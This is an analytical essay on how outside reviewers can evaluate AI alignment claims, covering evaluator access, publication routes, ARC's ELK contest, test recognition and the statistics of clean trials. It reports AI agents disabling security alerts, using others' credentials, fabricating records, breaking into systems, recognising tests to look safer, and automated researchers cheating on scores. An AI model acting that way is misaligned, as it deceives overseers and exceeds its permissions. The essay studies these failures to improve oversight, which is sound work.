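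Three senior people at Transluce signed the letter, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. Two months later, Transluce accepted a six-week engagement at OpenAI with access well below an employee's. This can be consistent with signing the letter, because Transluce may learn more by starting than by refusing, and the two organizations intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access, in early 2027. But accepting such limited access suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power. If one of them insists on all five conditions, the developer can choose another or have none.

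### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A bank knows more about its loans than any outsider, just as a developer knows more about its models. An examiner or evaluator who works inside the company has a better chance of noticing a problem before it harms the public.

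The most obvious difference is size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Krell's job may give him an interest in calling for more auditors, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point.

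Even with a larger team, outside evaluators wouldn't have a bank examiner's legal authority. In the United States, the law lets federal examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers. The bank can't reject an examiner it dislikes or withhold a file because it contains trade secrets.

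Payment works differently too. National banks fund much of their own supervision through compulsory fees, which they can't withhold after a bad report. AI developers could pay their evaluators without the usual conflict of interest if a law fixed the amount and someone else chose the evaluator.

METR can tell the public what it thinks of Anthropic, subject to redactions, whereas bank examiners normally have to keep their reports confidential, partly because bad news about a bank could start a run on it. Publicity is METR's main source of influence. Publicity would work best against a company that was worried about its customers or a pending stock market listing, and less well if competitors had the same problem.

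Suppose METR's researchers at Anthropic found that a new model was deceiving the staff who monitored it. They could tell the safety team, argue with its leaders and publish a warning. Anthropic might well stop using the model, as OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. If Anthropic instead decided that its safeguards were good enough, METR could not order it to stop. A bank examiner could call on an agency with legal powers, but METR has none to call on. Anthropic's draft bill would partly change this by requiring evaluators to report imminent catastrophic risks to the Department of Commerce.

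## Where can an outsider take a claimed solution?

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. An outsider with a method but no invitation, such as MiguelDev, can post the method on a forum, submit it to a journal or conference, apply for a grant, enter a contest or write to a research group. Most people who read these submissions are deciding something other than whether the method works.

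| Route | Who reads it | Usual wait | What a favourable answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | A moderator, then anyone who is interested | Days for approval; comments may never come | The post is worth discussing |
| arXiv, an open archive of research papers | A volunteer moderator | Days | It looks like a research paper in the right field |
| Machine-learning conference | A few assigned reviewers | Months | The reviewers found it sound and interesting |
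| Alignment Journal | An editor and paid reviewers | The goal is about a month | The claims deserve belief and researchers' time |
| Grant programme | Staff and outside experts | Weeks or months | The research is worth paying for |
| Prize contest | The organisers | Depends on the contest | The entry met the contest's rules |
| Letter to a research group | Whoever opens it | No limit | Somebody is interested |

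### Forums and the flood of submissions

A LessWrong moderator looks at a new user's first post before it goes live. Moderators don't have time to study every post, so one moderator advised newcomers to explain in about three sentences whom the post is for and what its main point is. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, which is mainly for established researchers, though Forum members can promote a good LessWrong post to it.

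Once a post is approved, experts can criticize it within hours, for free, but nobody has the job of reading it. The new Alignment Journal argues that online work often lacks deep expert review unless it is among the most popular. The journal has an interest in saying this because it hopes to do better than the forums, but MiguelDev's six comments are consistent with the claim.

Chatbots have made the moderators' job much harder. One LessWrong moderator reported about a dozen new posts a day that were obviously written by AI, and said the team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, or about 25 to 75 seconds per post. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which also hosts discussion of AI safety, has a similar problem. *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a complaint from a daily reader, describes 15 to 20 posts a day in total. Many were long, vaguely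 titled and by new users, and the reader found that such posts were usually entirely AI-generated.

If a competent reader spent two hours on each of LessWrong's dozen daily posts, the work would take 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. Many of the posts presumably have nothing to do with alignment, but somebody has to read far enough to find out. In 75 seconds per post, a moderator can recognise a chatbot's style but can't check an argument, so they would probably reject a sound method written in that style along with the rest.

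LessWrong used to bar first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Under rules from 2026, it requires authors to put text that a language model wrote or substantially edited into marked blocks that name the model. A new user's post is unlikely to be approved if it consists mostly of these blocks. Authors can still use AI for research, code and light editing. Software rejects posts that score too high on a test for AI writing, including posts by established users, and the moderators planned to make the test stricter.

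The moderators' main reason for the rule is that readers treat a post as evidence of what its author believes. If a reader asks why the author is confident of a claim, the author may have to admit that a chatbot wrote the sentence. Some users objected that the rule was too broad. Neel Nanda, who researches interpretability at Google DeepMind, dictates drafts, has Google's Gemini tidy them up, and then edits the result. He thought the rule would make him label several of his widely read posts as AI output. The moderators looked at those posts and told him they were fine.

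A newcomer may find it harder to get a mistaken rejection reversed. One user said that LessWrong had rejected their post as AI-generated although they had not used a language model. Another critic argued that good automated alignment research should be enough by itself, and that the rules would drive it elsewhere. This objection has become stronger since Chen and colleagues showed that AI systems can devise useful alignment methods, but moderators still need a way to find the good posts among the dozen they receive each day.

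### Advice for people who think they have a breakthrough

Many weak submissions come from sincere people whose chatbot has told them that their idea is important. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a LessWrong post, the author lists some warning signs, such as a long conversation with one chatbot, new terminology and no previous peer-reviewed work in the field. The post recommends three steps:

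1. Give the idea to a different frontier model, with its memory switched off, and ask for a critical analysis without saying whose idea it is. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
2. Turn the idea into a specific prediction that could fail, register the prediction publicly, and run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest and simplest account possible, with links to the data, and ask politely for feedback.

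The first step takes a few minutes and could save a human reviewer hours. But the author may keep talking to the new model until it becomes flattering too. eggsyntax also warns against taking the criticism back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away.

In the comments, Charlie Steiner objected that plenty of good science has no experiment or preregistered hypothesis. He thought it was more important to know the current state of the field and do the hard work of making an idea useful to other scientists. But he agreed that a registered prediction is a good way for an unknown author to convince sceptics, because they can check it easily. The three steps suit someone with a training method quite well, but an alignment theorist with a proof would need different advice.

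### Archives, conferences and journals

Putting a paper on arXiv makes it easy to find and cite, but the archive's moderators don't check whether the paper's results are right. A new author often needs an endorsement from an established one, so an outsider may need a favour from a researcher before any reviewer sees the paper.

Archives have also had trouble with AI-written papers. One audit of arXiv and three other collections conservatively estimated that papers cited 146,932 non-existent works in 2025. Cohen (2026), the director of the social science archive SocArXiv, writes that it turned away most papers about AI for around three months from November 2025, to relieve its moderators and allow time to write a policy. During that period, someone with a good paper proposing an AI model would have had to submit it elsewhere.

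Machine-learning conferences, unlike forums, assign reviewers to every paper that passes the initial checks. However, the Alignment Journal describes these reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated, and says conferences put too much emphasis on short-term gains in what models can do. Workshops are more open to unusual alignment papers but are worse at filtering out bad ones. Established journals in other fields are slow, and their reviewers often don't know the alignment literature.

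The journal plans to pay reviewers about $500 to $2,000 per paper, with a bonus for finishing before a four-week deadline. Each accepted paper will come with a "reviewer abstract", in which a reviewer explains the paper's strengths and weaknesses and who should read it. That would help a busy engineer much more than just knowing the paper was accepted. The journal considers about $3,000 per paper reasonable to spend on reviewers. At that price, reviewing LessWrong's dozen AI-written posts a day would cost about $13 million a year. AI review could be a cheaper first filter, since one specialised service the journal has considered charges $30 to $50 per paper and takes about half an hour.

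In *An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026), the managing editors describe publishing papers about a month after submission as an ambitious goal. The journal at first took submissions by invitation only, and it planned to open to everyone in October 2026. A commenter suggested that authors pay a deposit, which they would lose if reviewers judged their paper worthless. When one of the organisers worried that universities might balk, the commenter proposed asking only independent researchers for it. That might deter bad papers, but outsiders would have to put down money to submit when university researchers would not.

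The Alignment Journal's editors would probably reject MiguelDev's method before sending it to a reviewer. They look for claims that would still matter if any particular model or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. They reject training techniques that lack a principled basis and are supported mainly by their performance. His method, supported by a high shutdown rate on GPT-2 XL, would fall into that category unless he could explain why the training should work on other models.

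Acceptance would give a method some practical authority. The journal's advisers include Jacob Tsimerman of OpenAI's safety team, and one of its senior editors leads a team at Google DeepMind. Both could easily mention a good paper to colleagues who train frontier models. But a reviewer can recommend a paper without endorsing it, and developers don't have to act on a paper the journal accepts.

### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

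In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, ran a contest that came much closer to what MiguelDev wanted. ARC set a single problem, published the conditions for winning, and planned to evaluate every proposal it received before 15 February.

The problem was "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), or getting an AI system to report information it holds internally. In ARC's standard example, a camera films a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor may represent the theft internally even though the image looks normal. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer people's questions.

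Developers would train the reporter on questions whose answers people know. An honest reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, would do well because it reports the information the predictor has. But a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the camera would believe, would do equally well on those questions. The two give different answers only when the camera footage misleads people, and then nobody can grade the answers correctly. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help, because a model that gives the answers people are likely to believe will say yes, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates.

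Entrants had to propose a way to train the reporter that would produce the direct translator. ARC's judges then looked for a counterexample, a plausible way the AI system could work in which the proposed training would still reward a dishonest reporter. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 to $50,000 if defeating it required a counterexample that ARC had not already published.

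One group of entries suggested rewarding reporters whose answers varied more. The camera shows the same thing whether the diamond is there or a picture has replaced it, so the human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator gives different ones. The judges' counterexample was a reporter that used the predictor's internal state to choose randomly among the possible explanations of the image. Its answers would vary a lot but be no more honest. ARC had published this counterexample beforehand, so the best of these entries received only an honourable mention.

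Sam Marks won a prize for a cleverer idea, which was to penalise a reporter that changed its answer sharply when the world had changed only slightly. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might put a false picture in front of the camera a little faster each time, until the switch happened between two frames. The direct translator would report every theft, but the human simulator would report thefts only until the switch became too fast to see, and then suddenly say that the diamond was safe.

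To use this in training, developers would need to measure how much the world had changed, most obviously by comparing the predictor's internal states. The judges pointed out that a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the internal state but reverses the sentence's meaning, so the penalty could fall more heavily on the honest reporter. The proposal did not solve the problem, but it earned a prize because this counterexample was new.

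The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize. *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. More than a quarter of the entries received money. ARC published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the submissions. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

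The judges could review many ideas this way because they could refute a proposal by thinking about it, without training a model. At two hours per entry, 197 proposals would take one person about ten weeks. But ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so the judges could reject one that would have worked on most real systems. They also admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. They apologised for their mistakes but did not have time to correct them.

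Entrants didn't always understand ARC's verdict. One entrant posted two rough ideas on LessWrong's copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals* and asked why ARC had judged them to be covered by existing counterexamples. Still, that person knew which standard the ideas had failed to meet. Most people learn less than that when a moderator rejects their post or an expert ignores their email.

The winners included established figures, such as Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, and lesser-known people. An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, seems to have been harder for outsiders to win. After it had made 16 awards, a LessWrong user could not find a winner with a full-time job outside alignment.

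As of December 2026, there seems to be no open contest that promises to judge every alignment proposal. A new one would also need a way to handle proposals written with chatbots, since ARC held its contest before ChatGPT came out. If each of 197 people could now submit ten plausible proposals with almost no effort, reviewing them at two hours each would take nearly two years of full-time work.

### Grants and letters

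A grant can pay for the experiment that a method needs. Besides the UK's Alignment Project, an outsider could try the new Transformative AI Fund, which will have full-time staff. It is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants for AI safety work and is closing.

Writing to a research group is the quickest route if it works. A commenter on eggsyntax's post recommended sending a polite email with one or two brief results and asking what to do next. The aim would be to help the researchers, perhaps by co-writing a paper, rather than to demand a ruling. One author who had developed a theory with some help from AI wrote to several experts and never heard back, and guessed that they were swamped with nonsense that looked much like the theory.

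### When publication could be dangerous

Some alignment methods also make AI systems more capable or useful. Training with human feedback was partly meant to make models follow people's intentions, but it also helped turn them into popular commercial products. MiguelDev worried about this when he first asked his question, and said that one step of his shutdown mechanism was potentially hazardous.

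Publication routes are poorly suited to such a method. LessWrong is open to everyone. The Alignment Journal keeps its reviewers' discussions confidential, but authors must first post the paper on a public archive under their own names. The journal exempts types of paper that the archives don't accept, but doesn't list danger as a reason for exemption. ARC's contest allowed more privacy because entrants sent their proposals to the organisers, who did not publish all of them. A grant application is also private at first, but in the Alignment Project, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could score applications, which would be a problem for anyone who mainly feared that a frontier developer would misuse the method.

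No organisation seems to offer outsiders a standing confidential review service, so MiguelDev would have to arrange a review himself. He could publish the claim and the test results without the hazardous step, and show that step to one researcher who had agreed to keep it secret. He could also let reviewers send instructions to the trained model without telling them how he had trained it. They could see whether the model stopped, but not whether he had trained it on the same tests or whether the method would work on another model.

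An outsider who worries that someone will take credit for the idea could publish a cryptographic hash of the full description. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the text is practically impossible to recover from the code. Revealing the file later would prove that the outsider had written it by the date the hash was published, but it would not persuade anyone that the method works.

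Secrecy is a serious disadvantage for an unknown author. Reviewers already see many grand claims with missing details, and a request to sign a confidentiality agreement gives them another reason to decline. Most new methods fail, so most authors who keep theirs secret will lose useful criticism without preventing any harm. The best compromise is probably to ask one trusted expert whether the supposedly hazardous step is dangerous, and to publish everything if the expert thinks it isn't, though this depends on finding an expert who is willing to look.

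### From a shutdown claim to a larger trial

If MiguelDev started again in December 2026, he would first need a narrower claim than having found a shutdown mechanism. He might claim that his training stories make a particular open model, working as an agent, stop its task when an operator tells it to, even if it has nearly finished. A reader could understand this claim in a minute, and an experiment could prove it wrong.

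He would ask a fresh chatbot to criticise the plan, and then register a prediction, such as that the agent will stop in at least 190 of 200 new tasks. For comparison, he would also train a second copy of the model on the same number of stories unrelated to shutdown. His program would have to record whether the agent took any further action after the order to stop, whereas in his 2023 test the model only had to write "activate oath".

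If the trained agent stops in 192 tasks and the comparison copy in 120, that would be decent evidence that the stories affected that model in those tasks. He could then write two pages in his own words, attach the code and data, and post them on LessWrong. A moderator would have to approve the post, and a competent reader would have to care enough to look for flaws. That reader might notice that every order to stop used similar wording, which the outsider could fix with another week of tests.

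The next step would be a trial on a much larger open model, which could cost more than he can afford. A funder might pay for it if its staff found the first result interesting. If the funder has a deadline and promises to reply, this step depends less on personal goodwill than the others do, although he still has no right to the money.

After a successful trial, MiguelDev could ask a frontier developer to train two copies of one of its own models, one with his stories and one without. His best chance would be to send a safety researcher there a one-page summary, the results so far and an estimate of the computing time needed. The researcher would have to open the email, repeat the small trial and persuade colleagues to give up computing time they could use for their own ideas. If no reply came, MiguelDev would not know whether the researcher had found a flaw, been too busy or dismissed the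 email as another claim of a breakthrough generated by a chatbot.

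## Could any reviewer tell whether a solution works?

If a frontier developer trained two copies of its model for MiguelDev, and the copy trained on his stories obeyed every order to stop, he would have good evidence of how that model behaves in those tests. He still wouldn't know whether it would stop in real use, or whether the same stories would work on a more capable model. A regulator who could demand every file at the company might not know either. Authority and access let a reviewer collect evidence, but some alignment claims may be impossible to settle with the evidence a reviewer could safely collect.

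### Judging and inventing

Jan Leike thinks evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, which he wrote in 2022 while working at OpenAI, he proposed that AI systems should produce most alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it. This only helps if judging a proposal takes much less effort than inventing it.

Leike starts with other fields where checking work is easier than doing it. Most computer scientists believe some mathematical problems have solutions that are quick to check but extremely slow to find. A football fan can see who is winning without being able to play, and a shopper can compare two phones without being able to build one. Research is harder to judge, but Leike points out that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, typically takes over 1,000 hours to write and about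 12 hours to review. Reviewing committees still agree with each other on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

Leike infers that alignment research is probably also easier to judge than to do, though he acknowledges that his examples don't prove it. The NeurIPS figure is weaker support than it looks. The conference rejects most papers, and two committees that each accepted a quarter of them at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Reviewers can also agree because they share a mistake. Leike adds that if judging were no easier than inventing, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find its own solution. That would be terrible, but that doesn't show that judging is easier.

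Leike also lists exceptions, where checking is harder than producing. For example, it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a given squiggle is your signature. A more worrying exception is that someone can plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who didn't know this trick could read the training code and find nothing wrong.

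John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks it is misleading to say that checking a solution is easier than finding one. People who say this usually have in mind problems with easily checked answers, since those are the easiest to set, sell and delegate. Other problems are harder to check than to solve. For example, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can tell whether any given program will stop.

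Critics reply that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program. The reviewer can send back a confusing one and ask for one that obviously stops. Someone reviewing alignment methods could likewise reject everything they can't follow. This would exclude some good methods but would be safe as long as the methods they could follow had no hidden flaws.

Wentworth also argues that an AI system searching for alignment proposals that experts approve of will almost certainly return one with hidden flaws. Of all the possible ten-page documents that an expert would accept as good proposals, only a tiny fraction would also meet the further, complicated condition of actually being good.

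One objection is that this argument would also apply to human research, since people want approval too. Wentworth answers that people can examine the reasoning behind a proposal and show it to others, and that it is harder for a person to fake a whole train of thought than a result. It might be easy for an AI system to write a human-looking explanation that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. His argument is therefore strongest against a system trained only to win approval, and much weaker against an honest researcher who makes ordinary mistakes.

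A more hopeful reply is that flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points them out. The judges in ARC's contest relied on this when they answered proposals with counterexamples. AI systems could help find flaws, and Leike cites an experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. However, that model was not superhuman, and the task was not hard for people.

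In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AISI explain why this might stop working. They accept that experts can reliably check some parts of alignment research, such as mathematical proofs. They worry more about judging what an experiment implies about a model's alignment, because experts have no clear criterion for that and often get it wrong. If developers train an AI researcher on experts' approval, training removes the mistakes that experts notice and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining mistakes may also be unlike a person's. For example, an AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test" and so tell the model being tested what the test is for.

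Leike is probably right about most proposals from outsiders. A competent reader could find the main weaknesses in MiguelDev's method in far less time than he took to develop it. Wentworth's argument matters more when a powerful AI system produced the proposal or when the claim is about how such a system will behave.

### The test nobody can run

Scientists often misjudge ideas and find out later. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that alignment researchers can't count on being corrected in this way. His argument, in an essay published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has four steps:

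1. Developers can safely train and test a misaligned model only while it is too weak to cause a catastrophe.
2. The alignment method has to work on a model that is strong enough to cause one.
3. A stronger model has options that weaker models lacked, so new problems can appear, and old ones can return after developers thought they had fixed them.
4. If the method fails on such a model, nobody gets to try again.

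Yudkowsky's example of a late problem is a model that acts aligned in order to deceive its developers. A weak model would gain little from this, so tests on weak models might never reveal it. He still thinks people would solve alignment in a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts.

The fourth step is the most disputed. According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who left his safety job, argues that developers can fail many times and recover, because models improve smoothly and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. People were still able to stop OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face, which gives his view some support, but those were models that people could still switch off. Smooth progress would make each new model less surprising, but it wouldn't let a reviewer identify the first model that people couldn't stop.

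Researchers can also try to produce future problems early. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, values "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deception, to see which remedies work. Yudkowsky agrees that this could help, but researchers would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce it in the right form and find a remedy that still worked on the stronger model. A reviewer could check whether a remedy fixed the artificial fault, but it would be much harder to check whether that fault accurately reproduced one that did not exist yet.

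### How OpenAI measures alignment

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't test a model in every situation the model might face, so it relies on indirect evidence. It keeps fixed sets of tasks for known problems and runs them on each new model to see whether those problems are getting better or worse. Some of the tasks test whether an agent bypasses an explicit refusal of permission, or hides from the user an obstacle that stopped it from finishing the job.

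OpenAI also monitors what its models do during training and in its own researchers' work. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it misread the instruction as covering them too. A fixed test would probably not have checked for that mistake. But OpenAI's monitors can miss misbehaviour, and its researchers use models differently from most customers.

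Some failures are too rare or dangerous to wait for. OpenAI therefore gives "auditor agents" large amounts of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents change the task, see how the model responds and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user.

OpenAI considers these kinds of evidence stronger together than any one alone, but how much stronger depends on whether they have the same blind spots. Three tests that each have a 10% chance of missing a misaligned model would all miss it once in 1,000 times if their mistakes were independent, but once in ten if they all failed for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues think shared blind spots could make an overall safety assessment badly wrong even if every study in it were correct. They are most concerned about cases where copies of the same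 AI model write the tests, run them and interpret the results.

### Tests that models recognise

All these methods become less informative if the model knows it is being tested. It may behave better or worse than usual. A recent OpenAI study found that models that often engage in "metagaming", or thinking about how they will be judged in a test, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, although they overstated the failure rate.

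A model may also change its behaviour based on a guess about who is asking. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer ones no longer do, so a reviewer can't rely on the reasoning to show whether a model has recognised them. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt said the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

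Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample models' behavior when the models don't detect that they are being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help anyone anticipate problems. Auditors probably need to supplement those samples with tests of dangerous situations, which rarely come up in ordinary use. They still need the samples because such tests are hard to make realistic.

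Training against deception is particularly hard to judge because models can recognise when they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested training meant to stop models from scheming. The models took fewer covert actions in tests after the training, but they may have done so partly because they recognised the tests. Honest conduct and better test recognition would both reduce covert actions in tests, but only honest conduct would carry over to real use.

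In a hypothetical example, a model acts covertly in 100 of 1,000 tests before training and recognises none of them as tests. After training, it acts covertly in only 10, which looks like a tenfold improvement. But if it now recognises 900 of the tests and never acts covertly in those, all 10 covert actions happened in the 100 tests it mistook for real work. Its rate there is still 10%, so training has only taught it to recognise tests.

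A reviewer with the individual results could look for this pattern by comparing the tests the model recognised with those it didn't. The comparison would be imperfect because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the most realistic-looking tests may differ in other ways. An experiment like Apollo and OpenAI's can show that a trained model acts covertly less often than an untrained one on the same tests, but not how often the trained model would act covertly when it had a real opportunity and saw no sign of a test.

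Training can make matters worse. According to the introduction to Christiano and Wiblin, models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. Paul Christiano calls present fixes "promising but partial" and leads work at the Alignment Research Center on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely. His doubts suggest that a falling rate of detected cheating is poor evidence that a fix works unless the reviewer also knows how good the detector is. They don't show that any particular fix has failed.

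### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

Even if models never recognised tests, a clean record would only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean record, a reviewer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest remaining rate, which is about 3/*n* because ln 0.05 is about −3.

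After 3,000 trials without a failure, the model could still fail as often as once in every 1,000 uses. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the reviewer would need 3 million trials without a failure. If each trial were an hour-long task for an agent, 1,000 copies working around the clock would take about four months, and developers often release a new model sooner than that.

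The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A test set might contain 30 situations, each with 100 slightly different wordings. If the model behaves the same way in all 100 versions of each situation, the reviewer has effectively run only 30 trials, and the limit is one failure in ten.

A developer can also get a clean record by testing many versions of a model. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tested 14 equally unreliable versions, there would be about an even chance that at least one had a clean record. Someone who saw only that record would think the version was more reliable than it is. Reviewers therefore have good reason to ask how many versions the developer tested, and to run new trials on the one it chose.

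Above all, the trials have to resemble real use. Chatbot conversations, however many there are, can't establish an upper limit on how often a model would disable its monitor if it controlled the company's servers. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell thinks companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. To demonstrate that, developers would need to understand why the model behaved well, not just count its successes, so that they could predict what it would do in situations they hadn't tested.

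### Choosing the better method

Reviewers have an easier task when they only have to judge which of several methods most reduces a known problem. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported on Anthropic's automated researchers, which devised training methods for ten such problems. The team took several precautions that reviewers could copy.

Five automated researchers worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and never saw the test questions. The team scored each method on three to five benchmarks, using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. For example, a method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect result on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40% rather than 50%. A method that brought no improvement on even one benchmark would score zero. The team also disqualified methods that significantly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

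The winning methods also worked on benchmarks that the team had kept hidden. But when the automated researchers had only one benchmark to work on, their method didn't generalise. A regulator that relied on a single published alignment test would risk getting models that did well only on that test.

The 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten problems. The team implemented each idea and trained the model three times with different random starting conditions. On all seven, the best automated method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

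The contest favored the automated researchers, which could see their scores and try again, while the people had to submit an idea and leave it. Each winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150, and the highest of that many noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that AI systems can find useful training methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour the team paid people, but it isn't good evidence that they understand alignment better than experienced researchers do.

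The team's monitors found automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others tried to copy the format of a benchmark or disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the team reported came from a confirmed case of cheating, though the monitors may have missed some cheating. A reviewer who received only a finished method from an AI system could not tell whether it had scored well by luck.

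Two good tests can also favour different methods. In one follow-up, the team had automated researchers look for more novel ways to reduce sycophancy. The resulting method did at least as well on the main benchmarks, but worse in simulated conversations where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour. Somebody would have to decide which result mattered more before calling either method better.

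In a test closer to a developer's real problem, the team also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on simulated conversations covering the ten problems, while the released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This suggests that a weaker model can help align a somewhat stronger one. But the team didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A model with low scores for ten known problems could also still have an eleventh that nobody has measured.

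### Should compulsory review wait?

If reviewers can compare methods but can't certify that one works, governments may have reason to wait before making review compulsory. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (September 2026) argued that much of the talk about auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse". An auditor needs a precise claim to check and an accepted way of checking it. Cotra thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good results on an alignment benchmark, outsiders often can't tell whether training has made the model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmark.

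She isn't opposed to binding standards or to outside investigation, which is part of her own job at METR. She wants investigators to act more like scientists by forming their own hypotheses about the risks and publishing as much of their evidence as they can. Developers could then try each other's methods, independent scientists could question the conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work. She expects the industry will eventually need common standards that are enforced uniformly, including across borders.

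Setting a standard too soon is dangerous. If a law required every model to score 95% on a certain honesty test, developers would train for that test, and the score would gradually stop measuring honesty. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warned that alignment work can create a false sense of security. They also described a "dangerous valley", in which better alignment makes a system safe enough for a company to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. An official certificate could make both problems worse, because customers and politicians might trust it more than the evidence justified.

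But waiting also has drawbacks, because developers will keep releasing models based on their own judgment. The evidence needed to support a standard is also unlikely to appear on its own. Cotra notes that competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private. A company that publishes its failed tests while its rivals publish only successes may look the least safe. A legal duty to disclose would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covered.

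Drug approval is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since requiring companies to prove that their drugs work led them to run many more controlled trials. Alignment researchers can run similarly controlled comparisons for faults they can measure, but not for a model that hides its aims or is much more capable than any they can safely test. A model that hides its aims could recognise a test and behave well until it ends, which a tumour can't do in a drug trial. Compulsory review would probably improve the comparisons that researchers already know how to make, but it might do little to help them evaluate either kind of model.

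It is probably best to require now that developers produce evidence and that reviewers examine it, without promising that a model that passes is aligned. A law could require developers to report how many versions of a method they tried, keep early copies of their models, and let outsiders run hidden tests on models trained with and without the method. None of this depends on agreement about what would prove alignment. Guest and colleagues went further and recommended licensing, which would let a regulator block a release that posed more risk than society would accept.

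Reviewers could use such a power fairly well when they had found something wrong. An agent that repeatedly disables its monitors is not reliably aligned, whatever theory of alignment turns out to be right. Deciding about an AI system that had passed every test would be much harder. Christiano says nobody has a quantitative model, or a set of similar past cases, that could show whether the risk of an AI takeover is 10% or 50%. A regulator that approved or refused such a system would be making a political decision about how much risk to accept, and it should say so rather than present the decision as a test result.

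Any standard would also need frequent revision. OpenAI warns that the evidence justifying confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. An alignment method that worked on one model would need new tests when a developer used it on a more capable one, whereas a drug regulator can approve a pill and expect the next box to contain the same chemical.
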